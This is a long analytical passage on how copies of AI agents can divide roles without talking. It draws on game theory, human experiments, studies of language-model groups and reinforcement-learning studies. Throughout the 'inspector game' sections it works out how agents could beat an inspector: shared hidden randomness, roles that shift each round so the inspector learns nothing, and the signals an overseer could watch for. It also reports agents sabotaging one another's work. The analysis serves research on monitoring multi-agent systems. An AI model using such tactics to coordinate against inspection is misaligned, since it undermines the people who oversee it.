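If both agents open the empty folder at the same moment, they both write the program. Timing therefore cannot guarantee different roles, which is why Dereniowski and Pelc assume that an adversary controls how fast their agents move. Agents on real computers rarely stay perfectly synchronized, so traces will probably lead them into different roles often enough to matter.

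### Solving the inspector game

Suppose first that the n agents in the inspector game all see a random draw that names one of them, each equally likely, and that the inspector cannot see it. The named agent takes the exposed role and the others hold back. Whichever agent the inspector examines has a 1/n chance of being the named one, so the group succeeds with probability (n − 1)/n. The agents must all see the same draw, and its meaning must be common knowledge.

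Without a shared draw, each agent can take the role independently with some probability p. Exactly one agent does so with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the inspector then examines a different agent with probability (n − 1)/n. The group therefore succeeds with probability

(n − 1)·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is highest when p = 1/n, which gives (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

| Number of agents | Success with a shared hidden draw | Success with independent choices |
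|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| very many | close to 1 | about 0.37 |

A larger group with a shared draw succeeds almost every time, because the inspector has more agents to choose from. Agents that choose independently gain little from a larger group, because even in a very large one, nobody takes the role about 37% of the time, and two or more agents take it about 26% of the time.

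Independent agents don't have to observe anything during the round, but they need to know the size of the group. If four agents each believe the group has ten members, they succeed with probability 0.22 instead of 0.32.

### Teams facing one adversary

So far the inspector has picked agents at random. A more capable inspector would work out who is likely to take the exposed role and examine that agent. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) analyses games of this kind, in which team members who all receive the same payoff face one adversary who receives the opposite payoff. Iimura (2024) explains that team members in this setting can talk before play but not during it, and cannot correlate their random choices.

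A team-maxmin strategy is the set of independent probabilities that gives the team the best result against the adversary's most damaging reply. Von Stengel and Koller's main result was that any such strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

In the inspector game with two agents, let p₁ and p₂ be their probabilities of taking the role. The group succeeds with probability p₂(1 − p₁) if the inspector examines agent 1, and p₁(1 − p₂) if the inspector examines agent 2. The product of these is p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂), which is at most ¼ · ¼ = 1/16, so the smaller probability of success is at most ¼. The agents reach ¼ when p₁ and p₂ are both ½. In larger groups of n agents, the best choice is also for every agent to take the role with the same probability, 1/n.

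Against an inspector who knows the plan, talking beforehand helps the agents only if it also gives them a shared random draw that the inspector can't see. Without one, their best plan is for everyone to behave identically, which identical agents can do without talking.

How much a team loses by lacking a shared draw depends on the game. In *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) define the "price of uncorrelation" as the team's best payoff with correlated choices divided by its best payoff without them. They prove that this ratio is at most mᴺ⁻² for N players, including the adversary, with m actions each, and that some games reach this limit. For two agents and an inspector with two actions each, the limit is 2. The inspector game reaches it, since the team's best payoff is ½ with correlated choices and ¼ without them. For ten agents with two actions each, the limit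 is 2⁹ = 512, but the ratio in the inspector game is only about 2.6.

A team version of matching pennies in Schulman and Vazirani (2019), *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, shows how large the loss can be. When the opposing team has picked a side, the first team wins only if all its members pick that side. A team of ten wins half the time with a hidden shared coin, but only once in 1,024 attempts with ten private coins. This game needs ten choices to match, whereas the inspector game needs only one agent to step forward. Preventing a group from sharing hidden randomness therefore most disrupts plans in which many agents have to get their parts right at once.

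Agents with a common goal can also fall well short of the team-maxmin result. Basilico and colleagues show that the worst Nash equilibrium can be infinitely worse, even with two team members. For example, if all four agents in the inspector game take the exposed role, no single agent can rescue the group by holding back, because the other three would still be exposed, so agents that consider only their own next change have no reason to make one.

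This assumes that the agents have the same interests. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players in Adversarial* (2025) notes that a team can be treated as a single player if its members correlate their choices and share one utility function. The agents may not share one if the inspector penalises only the agent it catches. Each may then prefer that another take the exposed role, and an agent chosen for it by the draw might refuse.

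The inspector game is easy to solve because its agents are interchangeable. In general, nobody knows an efficient way to find an exact equilibrium for a team against one adversary, so real agents may settle for arrangements well below the theoretical best. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals) extends work on approximate solutions from one adversary to several.

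### Stable roles and shifting roles

Agents can divide roles more easily if they play repeatedly. Suppose n agents see after each round how many of them took the exposed role. Each takes it with probability 1/n until exactly one agent does, and that agent then keeps it. The probability that exactly one agent takes the role in a given round is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average wait is 2 rounds for two agents, 2.6 for ten, and never more than about 2.7 for a group of any size.

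The wait is longer if the agents see only whether the group succeeded, because they cannot tell whether a round failed because too many agents took the role or because the inspector picked the agent who took it. On average, the first success takes 4 rounds with two agents and 2.9 with ten.

Even silent agents can thus reach stable roles quickly, but an inspector can learn those roles too. Once the inspector knows which agent holds the exposed role, it can examine that agent every time, and the group's probability of success falls to 0. If the inspector picks agents at random until it catches one and then keeps examining that one, it needs n rounds on average to find the exposed agent in a group of n. A group of ten therefore succeeds nine times on average before the inspector finds that agent.

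The agents could instead choose afresh in every round, each taking the role with probability 1/n. The inspector then learns nothing useful from earlier rounds, and a group of ten keeps succeeding 35% of the time. From the fourth round onwards, two agents that choose afresh have a higher expected total of successes against the inspector just described than two with fixed roles. For groups of ten, the same is true from the 24th round.

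With a new hidden draw in every round, ten agents would succeed 90% of the time indefinitely, but they would need a source of randomness that all of them can see and the inspector cannot. If the inspector sees the draw, it knows whom to examine, and the group always fails. Taking turns requires only one shared order, but the agents still need a source for that order, and an inspector that works it out can predict the next volunteer.

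Agents can therefore settle into stable roles easily, but those roles are also easy to inspect. Shifting roles are harder to inspect, but the agents have to keep coordinating. To do that they need something like messages, a common source of randomness or a shared rule, and an overseer can look for each of these. Without any of them, a group of ten must choose independently, which fails about two times in three.

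## Do people and language models manage to split a task without talking?

In theory, identical agents that cannot talk divide roles badly on the first attempt but succeed fairly quickly if they can keep trying. Psychologists and economists have tested people on such problems, and researchers have since given similar ones to groups of language models. Some of the tasks require matching, where everyone does the same thing, and others require splitting, where members do different things that fit together.

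### People matching each other

Schelling's students matched each other's answers well on informal questions, such as naming a meeting place or putting three letters in order. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied the same ability experimentally in *The Nature of Salience*, using games in which the players have identical interests and only need to coordinate.

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) also found that people often coordinate on an option with a striking label, as long as the players gain equally. Even slightly unequal payoffs removed much of the labels' effect.

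This could matter for dividing roles, because different roles are seldom equally attractive. If the inspector penalises only the agent it catches, an obvious way of choosing who takes the exposed role may work less well than "noon at Grand Central" did for Schelling's students, who had no reason to prefer another answer. This is an extrapolation, because Crawford and colleagues studied players trying to make the same choice, not take different roles.

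### Pairs of people splitting a search

In *Self-organized division of cognitive labor* (Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone, 2021), 45 pairs of students played 60 rounds of a search game. Each player searched a grid of 64 tiles, which hid a unicorn half the time, and had to decide whether it was there. Players earned 32 points for a correct answer and lost 64 for a wrong one. Each player also lost a point for every tile that both had uncovered. When there was no unicorn, both players earned 32 points if they searched different halves of the grid, but lost 32 if they both searched all of it.

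The players could not talk and did not know who their partner was. They could see their partner's answer and which tiles both had uncovered, but not the tiles that only their partner had uncovered. A player who had searched the left half and found nothing could therefore rely on the partner's answer for the right half, but had no way to propose that division.

By the end, 26 of the 45 pairs (58%) had split the grid successfully. There are about 1.8 billion billion ways to divide 64 tiles into two equal halves, but these pairs used only four kinds of split: left and right, top and bottom, centre and edge, and one in which one player searched everything and the other nothing. Focal points seem to help with splitting too, by reducing the possible divisions to a few obvious ones, but they don't determine which player gets which part.

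The pairs needed time to work out a split. Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone scored each round by counting the tiles that exactly one player had uncovered and dividing by 64, so a perfect split scores 1. The average score was 0.36 in the first round and 0.74 in the last. No pair settled on a stable split before round 11, and most of the successful pairs did so around round 20.

After a round in which two players had searched many of the same tiles, they split the grid best if one repeated its choice and the other changed. Players tended to repeat a choice that had scored well or that already looked like half of an obvious split. In one pair, player A had searched the right half while player B's tiles were more scattered. Both could see that the tiles they had in common were mostly on the right. In the next round, A stayed on the right and B searched the whole left half. B could infer roughly where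 A had been from the shared tiles, without a message from A.

Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone also simulated pairs in which both players followed the same partly random rule. Players that only favoured obvious regions did not learn to split the grid. They did learn once the rule also made them likely to repeat a choice that had scored well, and they learned faster when it made them respond to overlaps. Identical programs can therefore learn to split the grid as the students did, if they have a source of randomness and a record of what happened.

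In an earlier trial with only 16 tiles, players divided the labour less. They willingly uncovered the whole grid and accepted the penalty, presumably because searching everything took little effort.

### Larger groups of people guessing a number

Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, tested larger groups with a game called Group Binary Search. A computer picks a target between 51 and 100, and each member privately enters a number from 0 to 50. The group wins when the numbers add up to the target. After each round, the computer tells everyone whether the total was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much.

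The experiment involved 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17 people. Each group played ten games, and a game ended after 15 rounds even if the group had not found the target.

| Group size | Average rounds when told the size of the error | Average rounds when told only the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 4.31 | 6.78 |
| 4 to 7 | 8.72 | 9.78 |
| 10 to 17 | 11.05 | 11.95 |

A person searching alone with the best strategy would need about 4.6 rounds to find the target. Larger groups took longer because their totals swung further above and below the target, although groups of every size improved with practice.

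In the large groups, some people kept adjusting their numbers while others changed theirs little or not at all. Those who changed little helped by giving the rest a steadier total to correct, much as agents in the inspector game contribute by holding back. Large groups whose members differed more in how strongly they reacted found the target sooner. Members of small groups became more alike from game to game.

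However, the evidence for these roles is thin. Only four groups had ten or more members, and the differences between members grew significantly only in the games that revealed the size of the error.

*The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* (Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, 2024) draws on both games and a third one to argue that roles form when people adapt their behaviour to what they expect the others to do. This fits interviews from the number game, in which many members of large groups said they had stopped adjusting near the target because they assumed someone else would adjust. But in every large group at least one person had expected the others to overreact and moved the opposite way to compensate. Roberts and Goldstone calculated that the groups would have finished sooner if nobody had done this.

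Groups can be just as fast with much simpler behaviour. Roberts and Goldstone simulated players that each chose a random step size and reduced it only when the feedback changed direction. In the games with directional feedback, these groups needed 10.3 rounds on average, compared with 10.5 for the students. The simulated players had no beliefs about each other, so a group's speed is poor evidence that its members are anticipating one another. *Doing Your Own Thing, Together* (Goldstone, 2025), a talk abstract about several games of this kind, describes a more direct sign of roles: players become consistent in their own behaviour and different from the other players.

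### Why identical guesses overshoot

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of language models play the number game. Each agent saw its own earlier guesses and learned only whether the group's total had been too high or too low. The agents did not know how many others there were, unlike the students, who sat in the same room.

A single player could find the target by binary search, which means always guessing the middle of the remaining range. Suppose ten agents all do this, rounding down where necessary, and the target is 73.

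| Round | Each agent guesses | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | too high |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | too low |
| 4 | 9 | 90 | too high |
| 5 | 7 | 70 | too low |
| 6 | 8 | 80 | too high |

To reach a total of 73, three of the ten agents have to guess 8 while the other seven guess 7. If all ten keep changing their guesses together, the total swings between 70 and 80, because there is no whole number between 7 and 8. Each agent's correction would make sense if the others kept their guesses, but because all ten change at once, the total changes ten times as much as each agent intends. Ten agents that always guess alike can reach only multiples of ten, or about one target in ten.

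A group can hit the target by luck. If each agent flips its own coin to choose between 7 and 8, the total is 73 about 12% of the time, and a group that does this for ten rounds has a 71% chance of hitting the target at least once. A group's success therefore shows that its members guessed differently at the right moment, but they may not have taken on lasting roles. So it matters that Riedl also tested whether particular agents consistently guessed higher or lower than the others, or changed their guesses at a different rate.

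### Group size and randomness

Riedl's preliminary experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They covered every group size from 3 to 15 at 11 settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. With 50 groups for each combination, there were 7,150 runs.

Each additional member lowered the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by about 8%. At that rate, a group of 15 has a little over a third of the odds of a group of three. Larger groups of people had also found the game harder.

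Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. This fits the theory that private randomness should help identical agents, but the effect is surprisingly small, given that copies that never choose at random should fail at almost every target that is not a multiple of the group's size. It may be small because commercial models do not always give identical answers even at a temperature of 0.

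### Personas and thinking about the others

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions, all at a temperature of 1. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and some advice on strategy. In the persona condition, each agent also received a short description of a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who loves classical music. In the third condition, the agents had personas and Riedl also prompted them to consider what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing and how to complement them.

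Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the agents' behaviour did. Agents differed from each other in more of the groups when they had personas, and in still more when they were also prompted to think about the others. Riedl attributes the differences in the plain condition to noise and temporary drift, and those in the other two to more stable habits. In the third condition alone, the guesses of a few members reliably helped predict the group's next error, a sign that the group had stopped swinging unpredictably.

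In their written reasoning, the agents sometimes described taking a role that complemented the others'. One agent in the third condition expected that somebody might pick 9 or 10, and wrote that "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". But Riedl estimated that the third condition raised the success rate by only about 3 percentage points over the other conditions by improving how the agents complemented each other, and the range of plausible values included zero.

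The choice of personas did not seem to matter, nor did how much they differed. Riedl concludes that the agents needed some marker to base their differences on, but that almost any would do. This fits the theory that small differences in context can break the symmetry between copies.

The experiment has an important weakness as a test of whether copies can split a task. In all three conditions, the prompt told every agent to begin with binary search and guess the midpoint, which makes a group swing back and forth. Even the third condition presented thinking about the other agents as secondary. Some of the conformity therefore came from the instructions. The preliminary experiments did not include the binary search advice.

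Research on people offers a loose parallel. In *The Role of Different Thoughts in Tacit Coordination and Its Malleability*, Newman, Cao and colleagues (2026) interrupted pairs of people at random points during a coordination task to ask what they were thinking about. Pairs performed better when they were focused on the other person than on themselves. Short meditation exercises intended to influence performance and thoughts had no significant effect, so it remains unclear whether thinking about a partner causes better coordination.

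### Results from other models

Riedl repeated the main experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The table shows the share of groups that found the target.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

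With this many groups, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Personas probably helped Gemini and Qwen3, but the table contains no good evidence that the prompt to consider the others added anything.

Ten identical agents can reach only about one target in ten, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did about that well. Yet by Riedl's test, its agents differed from each other in 86% of the groups in the plain condition, a larger share than for Llama 70B or Gemini. To do better, agents therefore have to differ in ways that complement each other, and the small model's agents mostly didn't.

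Qwen3 had a different problem. When the feedback stopped making sense for a single searcher, its agents sometimes reasoned in circles without ever giving an answer. An agent might note that 8 was too low and 9 too high, then keep rereading the instructions and looking for a whole number in between. Others recognised that their partners' guesses might have changed but could not decide how to respond. Riedl got around this by adding a line that told agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering it more than once. That line may also have helped the groups play the game, because keeping the same guess is one of the useful roles in it. Qwen3's results are therefore not directly comparable with the others.

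All five models are now old. The Llama models date from 2024, and the others from July 2025 or earlier. Groups of these fairly weak models could often solve a splitting task despite unhelpful advice, but the results are a poor guide to how often current models would fail.

### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with newer models that show how similarly copies of the same model can behave. In one, 30 agents based on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each could create a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) and give it any name, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop".

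Two of those agents picked at random would both have chosen that name 35% of the time, although nobody had asked them to match. Branches are meant to keep work separate, so agents that choose the same name interfere with each other.

The same thing happened with larger decisions. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have used their communication channel to avoid this duplication.

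In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if everyone defects. Anthropic's agents could communicate, yet they all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. This is strong evidence that the agents behaved alike, but not that they are bad at dividing roles, because they could have done well without dividing roles if they had all cooperated.

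A shared job queue is a better example of a failure to split a task. The agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, so some needed to wait while others went ahead. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and many will run on different models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

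### Groups of newer models that divided their work

Other Anthropic experiments had more encouraging results. In one, 45 agents with identical prompts searched 15 software projects for security flaws. Over time they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaws. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that each worked alone on an assigned part of the code found 21.

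That comparison exaggerates the benefit of specialising. The group used about four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and roughly half of its findings were outside the areas the separate agents had been told to search. Within those areas, both methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Still, the experiment shows that agents that start with the same model and instructions can diverge.

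Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often proposed conflicting changes, and few of these became part of the shared code. Agents based on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely avoided such conflicts because most kept to their own files. Anthropic describes this as hardly working together, but it is also a simple way to split a task. Agents based on Sonnet 5 worked on each other's files more and still got most of their changes accepted.

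In another experiment, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They sabotaged each other's work, sometimes for hours. With the model Mythos 5, however, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In several, the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their own assignments. The contest gave them a way to choose one of three agents in the same position, which is the problem identical agents face in the inspector game.

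All of these groups could exchange messages. The bug hunters and the game builders had a forum, and the three rivals left each other notes in files and in the records of their changes. The agents may have negotiated their roles, so the experiments are weak evidence about tacit coordination. The results are still evidence against the idea that copies of one model are too similar to specialise.

### Do copies match easily and split badly?

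Suppose two copies of a model each choose once between options A and B, simultaneously and independently, and each chooses A with probability q. They choose the same option with probability q² + (1 − q)² and different options with probability 2q(1 − q).

| Chance that each copy chooses A | They match | They split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% |

The probabilities of matching and splitting add up to 1, so any habit that makes the copies better at matching makes them worse at splitting. At best, they split half the time. Two people with different leanings can do better. If one chooses A 90% of the time and the other only 10%, they split 82% of the time without discussion. But people don't always differ in ways that help, and the students in the search game also started badly.

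This limit disappears when the agents can try again and use earlier rounds as a precedent. Much then depends on the feedback they get. In the search game, each player could see where the two had overlapped, which hinted at what the partner was doing. In Riedl's game, every agent received the same "too high" or "too low", so only its own earlier guesses could distinguish it from the others. Even so, groups of the three larger models in the table found the target more than half the time.

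The claim that copies match easily and split badly therefore holds for agents that start at the same moment with the same information, but it is much weaker for agents that work together for hours and can see each other's traces. Neither Riedl nor Anthropic ran the most direct test, which would give the same agents a matching version and a splitting version of one task, with no advice on strategy.

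For a group facing a check, the consequences of failed attempts may matter more than the difficulty of the first attempt. The students lost only points while they worked out who would search where, and Riedl's agents lost only a round. Some failures in the inspector game do just as little harm to the group, such as when all four agents hold back and the inspector has nothing to find. But if two agents take the exposed role at once, the inspector catches one of them half the time, and a group that loses members or gets shut down at that point may never play enough rounds to settle its roles.

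## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning develop roles on their own?

When a group of agents fails in a training simulation, it starts again, and developers can run millions of rounds before anyone relies on the group. If dividing roles earns more reward, agents that train together have many chances to discover this.

### How joint training works

In reinforcement learning, an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that came before a high reward. With several agents, developers can reward each agent for its own results or give the whole team one shared reward. As in the experiments of Amir and colleagues, the agents can have separate neural networks or share one. A shared network often learns faster because every agent's experience improves it. A shared reward makes it hard to tell which agents earned it, a problem called credit assignment. If one agent in a team of six does nothing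 while the team scores well, that agent may become more likely to do nothing again.

The choice of network matters even in the inspector game with two agents. Suppose the agents have separate networks and a shared reward, and agent 2 happens to take the exposed role 60% of the time. If agent 1 also takes the role, the group succeeds only when agent 2 holds back and the inspector examines agent 2, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. If agent 1 holds back, the group succeeds 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time. Agent 1 therefore learns to hold back, which makes the exposed role more rewarding for agent 2. The small accidental difference grows into two fixed roles, and the group's success rate rises to 50%.

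If the agents share a network and observe the same things, they have the same probability of taking the role, and training cannot get them above ¼, the most that independent choices allow. To do better, they need an input that distinguishes them from each other.

### Hide-and-seek

In an early and well-known experiment, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps, as described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The agents shared a network, but each acted on its own observations. Each team also shared a reward. The hiders earned 1 point while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite.

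After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away before the seekers could move. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of a box, and the hiders responded by locking every box before building. The agents were not directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps, so they discovered these tactics themselves. The same stages appeared in three training runs. They also appeared when each agent had its own network, although learning then took more experience.

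The evidence for roles is weaker. When building a shelter, the hiders often fetched one box each, and teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider. Baker and colleagues correctly call this division of labour, but hiders that each fetch a box are all doing the same job, like the ten agents that each copy a tenth of a database. We also can't tell from the number of locked boxes whether any hider kept to a particular job from one game to the next.

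### Paying agents to have roles

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, tried to produce roles deliberately. They argued that a single shared network struggles to learn every job a team needs, while separate networks waste effort because agents with the same job each have to learn it alone. Their method lets agents share what they learn to the extent that their roles are similar. It works as follows:

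1. A network called the role encoder takes what agent i currently observes and produces a bell-shaped probability distribution. The agent's role, ρᵢ, is a random draw from that distribution and consists of three numbers.
2. Another network, the role decoder, converts those numbers into the settings of the agent's policy, so agents with similar roles act similarly.
3. Training adjusts all the networks to minimise L = L_TD + λ_I·L_I + λ_D·L_D. The term L_TD is the usual one, the error in predicting the team's future reward. The constants λ_I and λ_D set the weight of the other two terms.
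4. L_I makes roles identifiable. It is small when an agent's past behaviour is a good guide to the role that the encoder now gives it, which discourages roles from changing at every moment.
5. L_D makes roles specialised. For each pair of agents, the method estimates how well one agent's role fits the other's past behaviour and how different their behaviours are, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It penalises the pair if the two numbers add up to less than 1, so the agents must either fit the same role or behave differently. It also penalises large differences overall, which keeps the number of distinct roles small.

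Nobody told the agents which roles to adopt, but L_I and L_D reward them for having distinguishable roles even when those roles don't help the team win. The roles are therefore partly built in. *R3DM* (2025) still uses this approach, adding rewards for role-specific behaviour on the grounds that shared network parameters often hinder the diversity that a task needs.

The added terms improved results. Wang and colleagues tested their method on battles in the computer game StarCraft II, with five training runs per map, and it did substantially better than the alternatives. On one difficult map, a team of one flying medic and two types of soldier never won without L_I and L_D. With them, the medic's role became distinct first, at about the time the team started to win, and the roles of the two types of soldier separated later. But the roles on that map followed the unit types, so the differences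 were already built into the game.

A team of ten identical soldiers is a better test of symmetry breaking. Their roles depended on position at the start of a battle and later on remaining health, with the healthiest soldiers moving forward to draw fire while the injured ones fell back. Small differences in their situations were enough for the agents to take different roles, which they exchanged as those situations changed. On another map, two fighters walked ahead one after the other to set off enemy units that explode, while the rest waited at a distance. Going ahead is much like taking the exposed role in the inspector game, and a fighter has no reason to refuse because the whole team shares the reward. These descriptions come from individual battles, so it is unclear how reliably the same roles recur.

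### Pickers and cleaners

In the game Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick in an orchard. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and cleaning it earns nothing. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents on this game without role labels. Teammates shared rewards equally, and the researchers varied the team sizes, running eight trials for each arrangement.

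| Who shares rewards | Most common division | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| All six agents | 2 pick, 4 clean | high |
| Two teams of three | 4 pick, 2 clean | highest |
| Three teams of two | 4 pick, 2 clean | highest |
| Nobody | 5 pick, 1 cleans | low |

These are roles in the full sense, since pickers depend on cleaners for their apples, and cleaners depend on pickers to turn their work into reward. The division recurred across trials, but an agent that cleaned in one trial might pick in the next. Someone who knew the game and the rewards could have predicted roughly how many agents would clean, but not which ones.

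When all six agents shared rewards, too many became cleaners. A plausible reason is credit assignment, because each agent's choices affect a reward averaged over six agents less than one averaged over two or three, but Radke and colleagues did not test this. With three teams, both members of one team picked apples and relied on the other teams to clean the river. Agents can therefore settle into a division of labour with others whose rewards they do not share, even when it benefits one side more.

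In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) repeated the game with seven small language models. Each agent was a copy of the same model with fixed weights, plus its own adapter, a small set of additional weights that training could change. At every decision, an agent chose from a short list of currently possible actions, such as eating a nearby apple or cleaning up some dirt. All seven received the same reward, the number of apples the team ate.

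Without any role labels, three agents became eaters, three became cleaners and one hardly moved. The team averaged 93 apples per game, compared with 0.1 when all seven agents shared one adapter. The shared-adapter team sometimes reached about 55 apples during training but soon lost the ability, because the same weights had to produce both eating and cleaning.

Private adapters alone were not enough to produce roles. In another version, the agents wrote out their actions in a structured format instead of choosing from a menu. They averaged 60 apples, all seven ate, and the one that ate the most changed from game to game. Mao and Perrault think a fixed menu lets each agent commit to its own set of habits. The comparison suggests that roles increased the reward, although the menu may also have helped by preventing impossible actions.

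The exact division of roles is less certain than the reward. Mao and Perrault checked who did what in only one training run. They also report 57 to 60 apples for each of the three eaters, a total of more than 170, so these counts probably don't describe a typical game. Over five runs with each of four models, average scores ranged from 60 to 106 apples and often varied greatly between runs.

### When high reward hides an idle partner

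Mao and Perrault used the same training method in Overcooked, a kitchen game, on a floor plan where each of two agents had everything it needed to make soup. After training, the pair delivered an average of 6.8 soups per game, up from 0.2. But one agent used about 69% of its choices to load onions and also handled every later step, while the other waited 72% of the time, and the two never passed each other anything.

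The agents had different and lasting habits, but these did not complement each other. Alone in the kitchen, one agent delivered four soups and the other two. Together, that is nearly the team's average, so the second agent may have contributed a little, but it did so independently. The lack of coordination isn't necessarily a failure. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that specialised agents can lose time waiting for each other to finish a step, which self-sufficient agents avoid.

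In a different floor plan, the ingredients were on one side and the pots and serving window were on the other. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups on average, while each agent alone delivered none. The training method was the same, so the agents coordinated because the task required it.

Waiting can also be useful. In a third game, seven agents ate apples from six patches, and a patch died for good when someone ate its last apple. Before training, the agents emptied every patch by about the middle of the game. After training, roughly two agents harvested while the rest waited, and two or three patches survived to the end. An observer who recorded only that an agent was waiting could not have told the idle cook from the agents that helped by holding back. Running the agents without their partners, as Mao and Perrault did in the kitchen, is a better test of whether they depend on each other.

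### Avalon-M1: one model trained as an organisation

Larger language models can follow a role if someone gives them one. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the role descriptions from a group of agents working on mathematics problems. The share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 12% to at least 85% with all three models tested. Part of that rise may come from the new prompt, which asked every agent for its current best answer. The roles made the agents behave differently but did not improve the group's first answer.

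Training can produce such differences without a person specifying them. In *LangMARL* (2026), two coding agents at first both solved the whole problem, but after five rounds of training one wrote the code and the other reviewed and refined it. The method uses a language model to judge each agent's contribution. When the researchers replaced these judgements with one shared reward, performance clearly dropped in two games.

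In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) nevertheless trained a much larger system with one shared reward. Copies of a 120-billion-parameter model work together as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive. It reads the task, hires up to eight other copies as specialists, and writes a job title and description for each. All the copies share a workspace and message board, and they can message each other directly and read each other's complete logs.

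The chief executive assigns these roles explicitly, and the agents communicate freely. But no person decides which jobs to create for a given task, and training can change both that decision and how the copies do their jobs. The copies have identical weights, so they specialise only through context, meaning their job descriptions and what they have read and done so far.

For most tasks, the organisation made 16 attempts, and the researchers compared the total reward of each attempt with the average. If an attempt did better than average, training made everything the agents had written during it more likely, so a specialist that spent the whole time on a failed approach received the same credit as the one that solved the problem. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, encouraged the agents to work in parallel, because the organisation kept only the reward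 it had earned by the time the limit was reached. Organisations also lost reward if they hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the agents did not discover for themselves that working in a group was worthwhile.

### How the organisations changed

Training covered 147 kinds of task. As it progressed, the chief executive changed which roles it hired for, in ways that depended on the domain. The table gives the main changes in each role's share of hires, in percentage points.

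| Domain | Training tasks | Tests on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software | building −25.8, verification +13.5, leads +11.5 | building −7.7, verification +5.1, leads +4.8 |
| Science | research −14.3 | research −17.7, writing +9.3, verification +9.0 |
| Deep research | research −10.9, verification +6.4 | research −11.5, verification +7.4, writing +5.5 |
| Business | risk +5.8, building −4.2, execution −2.3 | strategy and planning +7.2 |

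The lead engineers made up about 1% of hires in software tasks for the first 80 of the 200 training steps and 11% by the end. They differed from their colleagues in behavior as well as title. In teams with a lead, specialists read the lead's log 15 times as often as another specialist's. The lead used the tools for productive work twice as much as the others and spent only 6.5% of its tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest.

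The share of organisations in which at least one agent evaluated another's work also rose, from 40% to 67%, and reviewing jobs rose from 13% to 26% of hires. The share of plans that split a program into components fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent built and others tested or reviewed rose from 22% to 49%. Some reviews clearly helped. On one mathematics task, an agent hired as a critic found a counterexample to a step in a colleague's proof, and the team submitted a different proof that earned full marks.

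Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that they imposed the chief executive role and that the model may have absorbed ideas about organisations from human writing. The lead engineer role, for example, could have come from descriptions of software companies. Still, the starting model already had this knowledge and rarely hired leads, so training changed how often it did so. The same trends appeared in many environments, including tests outside the training set, but they all come from one training run, and another run might produce different roles.

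### Whether the organisations' roles paid

The average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over the training run, including tests in which the model worked alone. After training, an organisation with up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher.

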